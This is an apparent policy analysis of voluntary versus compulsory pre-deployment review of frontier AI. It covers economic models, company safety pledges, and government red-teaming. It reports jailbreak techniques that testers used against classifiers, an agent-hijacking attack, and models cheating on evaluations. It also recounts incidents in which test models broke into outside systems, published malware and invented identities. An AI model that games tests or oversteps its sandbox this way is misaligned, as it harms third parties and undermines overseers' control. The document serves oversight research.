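Segerson and Miceli's working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) concluded that a regulator and a single company can always find an agreement that benefits both. If a law is likely enough, it can raise the company's effort to the ideal level, though it may not. With several companies, some may leave the work to others, which makes agreement less likely. Manzini's *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) found that the company with the most aggressive attitude towards controls essentially determines the outcome. By that logic, the developer least willing to accept testing could set the terms for the rest.

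An agreement is also less secure when the company can break it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that the regulator can respond to a broken promise only by asking for a law. The company then complies only if that costs no more than the future law, discounted for the wait. If the law and the lobbying against it would cost $10 million, and the company values a future dollar at 90 cents today, it will spend up to $9 million on compliance. A developer that expects the AI race to end before the law takes effect may value that dollar at 50 cents and spend no more than $5 million. It may even sign without intending to comply, to postpone the law.

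Companies can also weaken the threat of legislation by acting before negotiations start. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who has to work to persuade the legislature to pass a law. The more a company has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator tries less hard and gets a weaker agreement. In the model, the public would have been better off if the company had waited. A developer's own safety policy could have this effect even if the developer follows it faithfully.

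Making a law more likely doesn't always increase voluntary effort, though several scholars cited in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) think voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004) models an industry that can prevent a campaign for legislation by voluntarily doing just enough that the campaign isn't worth its cost. Suppose campaigning costs advocates a tenth of what the law would be worth to them. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, the industry prevents the campaign by doing a third of what the law would require. At 50%, preventing the campaign costs the industry more than risking the law, so it does nothing. At 90%, it does about 89% of what the law would require.

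A government may also choose a voluntary scheme because it can't pass a law, and the scheme then has little threat behind it. Lyon (2000) raises this possibility in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* for agreements that governments adopt when political opposition rules out pollution taxes. Brouhle and colleagues add that American agencies often can't credibly threaten new rules, because Congress limits their role in lawmaking. CAISI has the same problem. The approval bills in Congress give developers some reason to cooperate, but CAISI doesn't decide whether the bills pass.

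### Whether competition makes voluntary review collapse

Many people who favour mandatory review argue that developers will abandon voluntary review once it delays a valuable launch. One developer skips it and launches early, its rivals follow to protect their sales, and any company that stays loses business. Even a careful developer may leave because it thinks that falling behind would let less careful companies take the lead.

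People behave somewhat like this in laboratory games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players tended to copy their rival's choice from the previous round. In the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a race lasts nine rounds on average. Skipping safety always pays more within a round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance of losing everything at the end. The size of that risk affected players less than their rival's behaviour did, and its effect was not statistically significant in the regressions.

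Restraint looks more feasible in theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms can sustain a pattern in which the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. But all-out racing is also self-sustaining, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

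Those who think voluntary review can last reply that there are few frontier developers and that a government can see which ones take part. Five American companies have signed testing agreements with CAISI. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that a voluntary agreement can survive even if some companies do nothing. In their example, two firms each earn $100 and together emit 20 units of pollution. The government will tax both unless they cut the total to 16. Under the tax, each would earn $64. If they share the cut, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. One firm therefore makes the whole cut and the other contributes nothing, because the first firm would rather earn $84 than $64.

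That solution doesn't carry over directly to AI. One firm's pollution cuts can replace another's, but a developer that tests its own model twice as thoroughly doesn't make up for a rival's untested one. The government would have to threaten to pass a law if any frontier developer held out. With Dawson and Segerson's figures, a company that holds out gains $4 if no law follows and loses $32 if one does, so it should take part whenever the chance of a law is above about 11%. But if holding out would raise its earnings to $150 by taking customers from its rivals, the chance of a law would have to exceed 63%.

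The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. Suppose that skipping review lets a developer finish in 11 months instead of 12. If the first to finish takes the whole market, skipping raises the developer's share from 50% to 100%, and is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below about 50%. If the developers instead divide the market in proportion to their speed, skipping raises its share only from 50% to 52%, and is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 4%. Faster reviews help much less when the first to finish takes the whole market, because even a tiny lead is enough to win it. In Han and colleagues' model, the upper cut-off falls only from 78% to 67% as the speed advantage shrinks towards zero.

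*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models of AI competition mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, and that shared safety tests or profit-sharing could make AI development more cooperative. The close Arena scores described earlier also suggest that several developers can share today's market. But a developer that expects the next generation of AI systems to decide who wins will act as if the winner takes all, even if that expectation is wrong.

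A threat of legislation also works only if the law could come soon enough and there are few enough developers that one refusal could prompt it. If Congress would need three years to respond to a refusal and the developer expects a decisive lead within one year, the threat has little force. With five frontier developers, a single refusal might prompt a law, but with fifty, each could reasonably expect its own refusal to make no difference. Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements run by trade associations.

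Companies could instead pay an independent body to enforce their agreement. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, found that paying for enforcement makes an agreement harder to form but increases participation when one does form. Such an agreement can achieve its goal more efficiently than a tax only if the enforcer monitors companies much better than the government could, or can punish them more severely. AI companies that hire their own safety auditors might meet the monitoring condition, since an auditor inside the company can see more than an agency outside it. But unless the auditor can impose a penalty, a developer that expects to win the race can release its model despite a bad report.

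## How far companies have kept voluntary safety commitments

Han and colleagues' model gives little reason to rely on promises that nobody can enforce. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, and researchers have begun to check whether companies have kept them. The promises include allowing outside testing before release, protecting models from theft, publishing safety results, and stopping work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

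### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledges. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

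The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 companies at 100% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% | Anthropic at 100% |
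| Research risks to society | 55% | Google at 100% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 53% | Anthropic and OpenAI at 100% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws | 35% | Anthropic and OpenAI at 100% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | Six companies at 67% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at 100% |
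| Protect model weights | 17% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at 67% |

The 92% average for watermarking overstates how well the companies did, because eight of the 16 make no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but these reports also help advertise the models.

The results are weaker for the promises closest to pre-deployment review. Half the companies had published evidence of red-teaming by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) access to their models.

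The 17% average for protecting model weights is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The average counts Palantir as one of 11 companies that scored zero, but the detailed tables give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Protecting weights has the lowest score either way.

### What the scores can't show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, so the company may still have complied. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so actual compliance on security could be well above 17%. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the security indicators, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero.

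The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A larger gap is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. The researchers' automated search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so some of the practices that earned points may be older than the pledge.

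The study's clearest pattern is that the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at leading developers, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These are largely the same companies. The only July signatory outside the Forum was Inflection, which scored 37%. This suggests that signing early isn't enough by itself, though one company is weak evidence. Extra time is also a poor explanation, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

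Forum membership directly accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, because one indicator gave companies a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. All six members earned that point, and only one other company did.

Selection probably explains much of the rest. Forum members build the most powerful models and have more reason to test and guard them. Some commitments hardly apply to companies that mostly use other developers' models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better.

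Researchers would need scores from before July 2023, and scores for similar companies that never signed, to tell whether the pledge improved companies' practices or whether companies with better practices were more likely to sign. Suppose signatories had risen from 40% to 53% while similar non-signatories rose from 20% to 33%. Signatories would still score 20 points higher, but the pledge would probably have added nothing, because both groups improved by 13 points.

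### The Seoul commitments

The next major pledge was more specific. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks. The law firm Freshfields says the companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They were to release details of the thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

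By about the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

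Writing a framework is much easier than following it. xAI had published its framework, but the index's reviewers found no procedure at the company that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. By their own account to the Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their policies into practice.

The index also grades nine companies on 37 indicators of safety. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are best read as informed opinion. The Institute also campaigns on these issues, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Each expert could weight the indicators differently, and the panel was judging how safe the companies are rather than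 whether they keep their commitments.

### Late and missing safety reports

Some companies have published their safety reports late or not at all. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing the model card that described the model's safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI's equivalent of a model card, and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

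OpenAI's answer may have been consistent with its promise, because the White House commitments it signed covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. Google's reason is harder to accept, because the public could already use the model.

External testing can also come late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some of their tests only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. No other company in the institute's index disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so they may be no better.

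Anthropic reported smaller lapses of its own in October 2024. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can extend a deadline it set for itself after missing it.

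### Changes to companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk until April 2025, when the company loosened the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. The company also said that if it used the clause about rivals, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

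Google DeepMind has similarly weakened its commitments. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that it had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Google's stated reason was that some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, so whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. The reviewers found that Meta had weakened its pause pledge too. Both companies also widened their frameworks to cover new dangers, such as loss of control over a model.

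Anthropic has documented the changes to its commitments in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards whenever a model reached a set level of capability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The index's reviewers say Anthropic moved from promising a unilateral pause to considering one, depending on competitors.

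Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

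These reasons are plausible, but they also show how little the original promise guaranteed. The policy required the most when models became most dangerous, and Anthropic rewrote it before reaching that point. An earlier revision, which Anthropic called minor, had a similar effect on a smaller scale. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that level's security standard had to stop.

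The same policy did change the company's behaviour before that. To meet the third level, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy made it develop them. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but it is credible because the classifiers cost money to run and do little to attract customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

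Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it doesn't treat as binding. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it could have dropped the goal without breaking a promise.

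### Pauses without a binding pledge

Two leading developers have held back models in 2026 after loosening their pledges. One was OpenAI, which determined in August that an unreleased system, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. OpenAI's framework called for a halt to development at the critical level, so the pledge may have influenced the decision.

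OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could catch up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its firmer promise to pause, so a company that weakens a pledge may still act cautiously. But Anthropic decides when the pause starts and ends, and its rivals don't have to wait.

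### What happened in older industries

AI pledges are too recent to show how companies behave over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. But in its early years the programme required no outside audits, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

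King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical facilities at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions each facility had to report to the government. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given line of business, then compared how quickly members and non-members improved. Members improved no faster, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly.

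Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas the strongest companies were the first to sign the White House commitments. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore have made Responsible Care look worse than it was, and probably makes the AI pledges look better than they are. King and Lenox could avoid much of this problem because they had emissions data from before and after the programme began. AI researchers have no comparable data, partly because no law required companies to report the same facts every year.

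In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies follow through on commitments to police themselves. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had made such a commitment under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. They examined whether the facilities that had committed then complied better with the law.

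Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of compliance. The threat of a law may therefore persuade an AI developer to sign an agreement but not to keep it.

The EPA could already inspect these facilities and punish violations, so their self-policing supplemented a law. Most AI pledges began where no law applied, which limits the comparison. Short and Toffel's results are therefore better evidence for combining voluntary schemes with government inspection than for relying on pledges alone.

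### Which pledges changed behaviour

Competitive pressure explains much of the difference between the promises companies kept and those they weakened. Anthropic built classifiers, which it could do without losing its place in the market. A pause would have let rivals overtake it, and companies weakened their promises to pause as their models came closer to triggering them. OpenAI and Google openly acknowledge this problem in their clauses about competitors.

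The wording of a pledge affects whether anyone can detect a breach. Anyone can see that Mistral has not published a framework, but it is hard to judge whether a company has "empowered" its safety team. Promises that depend on a capability threshold are also weak if tests can't show when a model crosses it. When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards as a precaution, a burden it could manage. A company has less reason to treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold when it has promised to stop in response.

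Visibility alone, however, does not ensure that companies keep their commitments, since Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline publicly. The test of accountability used in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also requires that some outside body be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. The Seoul commitments gave nobody that role. The association behind Responsible Care could have filled it but didn't, whereas a regulator did fill it for the facilities that Short and Toffel studied. Some governments have since made publishing a framework a legal requirement, which makes the promise harder to drop. OpenAI now has a document, separate from its voluntary framework, that explains how it meets those laws (OpenAI, 2026).

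A promise to submit models for outside testing has some features of a pledge that lasts. It is specific, and the testing agency would soon notice if a leading developer stopped sending its models. It is also easy to keep as long as the tests are short and can't block a release. Past commitments give much less reason to expect a company to keep the promise when a test would delay an important launch and its rivals are free to go ahead.

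## What reviewers can test and what they miss

Even when a developer submits its model, review protects the public only if the reviewers find what is wrong with it. The chance that they do, *f* in the formula above, depends on what the developer lets them see, how long they have and which tests they think to run.

### How a government test proceeds

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, both then called AI safety institutes, published joint pre-release tests of two models, which UK AISI lists as OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agencies have since worked with both companies for months at a time. The fullest accounts of that work are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies had an interest in making the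 tests look useful, but they also describe serious flaws in their own products.

Testers usually want several versions of the model. They use a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed the trained refusals, to measure what the model can do, and a fully protected version to see whether an attacker could get the same help from the finished product. Anthropic supplied versions across this range so that testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also showed them the scores its classifiers gave to each attempt.

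OpenAI switched off some of its defences during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. This saved the testers time, but it means some of the attacks they found would be much harder for an ordinary criminal to discover.

Reviewers get varying amounts of time. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the testers tried again. With only one round, they could have found the first weakness but not tested the fix.

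Reviewers often test for dangerous cybersecurity capability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. They also build "cyber ranges", simulated networks that take many steps to attack. They must decide how much computing the model may use in the attempt, and UK AISI found that raising the usual caps changes the measured capability. A reviewer on a tight budget may therefore underrate a dangerous model.

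The most serious finding in tests of safeguards is a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses them for a wide range of harmful requests. The table lists some of the agencies' findings.

| Tester and target | Weakness | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites | Fixed within one business day |
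| UK AISI, on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks and ways to move harmful content past moderation | Better-trained classifiers, new product settings and changes to enforcement |
| Both agencies, on Anthropic's classifiers | A false claim that a human had reviewed the content got it past the classifier | Patched |
| Both agencies, on Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |

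CAISI at first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. This is the clearest case of a government tester finding something the developer had missed, but it isn't strictly pre-deployment review, because CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked it only after release. Anthropic says the agencies found weaknesses both before and after deployment but doesn't say how many they found before.

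Reviewers also read company documents. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products for misuse. These records all concern safeguards, but to judge the developer itself, a reviewer would need records of how it decided to release a model and whether any staff had objected. Neither company describes giving the agencies such records.

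Finally, the testers report to the developer, which decides what to fix. The public may learn little at this stage. In September 2025, for example, NIST announced that CAISI's work had led to security improvements but referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details.

### Goodwill and legal rights of access

Supporters of voluntary review argue that developers show more to a partner than to an inspector, and the record gives them some support. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for UK AISI and discussed problems with its testers nearly every week. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer which part of the system worries them. A company that expects a fine for each flaw may also send every answer through its lawyers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not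 rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The case for a legal right of access is that a developer that volunteers for review chooses what to show. Developers have most readily given access that improves their products, and they have less to gain from opening records that might embarrass them. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, would probably not have volunteered all the weaknesses that its supervisors found by using their power to inspect its books.

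A developer can agree to give reviewers more access than routine testing provides. After the security incidents described below, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that lets Anthropic employees share confidential information and gives METR transcripts from outside the period in question. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. But both sides must agree to any extension, whereas an investigator with legal powers wouldn't need Anthropic's consent.

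Voluntary cooperation has given reviewers deep technical access, while legal powers are more likely to get them records that a company would prefer to keep private. A law could guarantee a minimum of both and leave developers free to offer more. Developers might then offer only the minimum, so the law would need to require practical help, such as a working copy of the model without safeguards, as well as documents.

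### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the testers can be fairly confident only that fewer than 3 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. A product that receives 100,000 such requests a month might still answer 300 of them. If the testers made 10,000 attempts and all of them failed, that figure would fall to 30.

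The calculation also assumes that attackers will try the same things as the testers, but attackers will look for something new. Raconteur reports that UK AISI tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable. If a reviewer finds no jailbreak, there is probably still one that they lacked the time or ideas to find.

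Reviewers can still learn how hard a safeguard is to beat. By the end of its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. This is useful evidence that the safeguards had improved, though it would not apply to someone who had stolen the model.

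Scores can mislead in other ways. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

All of these problems get worse when staff and money are short. In May 2024, UK AISI had a technical team of just over 30 researchers, and it described itself that year as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. If a thorough review takes ten people three months, reviewing the 30 models that analysts expect above the American compute threshold by 2027 would take 900 person-months, or 75 people working for a year. A compulsory scheme could at least fund them through fees.

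### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Private auditors could increase the number of reviewers, but developers might seek out lenient ones. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state began requiring its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator.

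*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 factories in two industrial regions. About half the factories stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

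The fee was 45,000 rupees, or about $900, while factories in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. That lower price was usually less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors had not taken them.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, were above the legal limit, while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

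The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors in the reformed group can't explain the result.

Factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator used its powers. It cut off utilities or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

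The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were real. They also tested the reforms as one package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, though, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Gujarat's regulator acted on the results in 2015 by adopting random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network.

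### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that hires evaluators. The fund would have to pay enough for a real examination, because cheap audits in Gujarat were often done without taking the measurements.

Random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and choosing at random between two of them gives only modest protection. Random assignment also works only if the developer can't reject its evaluator, and under a voluntary scheme, a developer that is assigned a strict one can leave.

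For this reason, a legal duty may be more necessary for evaluator independence than for testing itself. But a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they failed to file an audit, yet about 30% filed none in each year of the study. Some had closed or said the rule did not apply to them, and others risked closure.

Re-checking is harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same method about ten days later. A second team of AI evaluators would need an unchanged copy of the model and its software, which the developer would have to keep. Pollution also had a fixed legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator with a reason to be lenient can choose an easy test without falsifying anything. Repeating that test would only confirm the result, so the second team would also have to judge the choice of tests.

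Government testers avoid the payment problem because neither UK AISI nor CAISI depends on fees from a developer that can dismiss it. But in a voluntary scheme they depend on developers for access, which a harsh public report may put at risk. The Gujarat study offers no evidence on this kind of pressure, though it does suggest that honest reports change behaviour mainly where someone is prepared to act on them.

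### Harm before a release date

Pre-deployment review can come too late even when the reviewer is honest and skilled. In 2026, several AI models entered or tried to enter outside systems while developers or evaluators were still testing them.

| Who was running the model | How it reached the outside | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in an internal evaluation | Exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Broke into Hugging Face's systems |
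| Anthropic, in tests built by an outside partner | A connection left open by mistake | Took data from one company and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| UK AISI, in a cyber evaluation | Internet access that the testers had allowed | Tried to insert malicious code into a public software project |

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving three models. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

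Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An outside reviewer would have depended on the company for these records, and the company itself needed two attempts to find all the cases.

In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. At first the company mostly blamed the faulty set-up, but in September it said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued their task recklessly. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. In reruns, it kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

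UK AISI had its own incident in late July during safety testing. It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access to measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent invented identities to persuade the person in charge of a software project to accept its code. That person refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

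A review just before launch would have come after these events for models still headed for release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend one of its models for general release, so such a review might never have covered that model.

Earlier testing of the models might not have helped either. Anthropic's pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later recreated those conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Reviewers learned what to look for from an accident,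 and can now test for this danger. UK AISI, for example, has found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### Reviewing models before internal use

One proposed remedy, in the SAFE AI Act, is to require review before models are used internally. Current rules cover these models only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally".

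Reviewers have to run a model to test it, and most of these incidents happened during tests. An earlier review would therefore have to start with the test environment. A check of the network connections would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The same check would have been less likely to stop OpenAI's models, because they used a flaw nobody knew about. At UK AISI the internet access was deliberate, so a reviewer would have had to challenge the institute's judgement that it was safe.

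Timing is also a problem, since a model changes throughout training. If a developer produced an important new version every month and each review took two weeks, its researchers would spend about half the year waiting. Reviewing only large jumps in capability would reduce the delay, but someone would first have to recognise when a jump had occurred.

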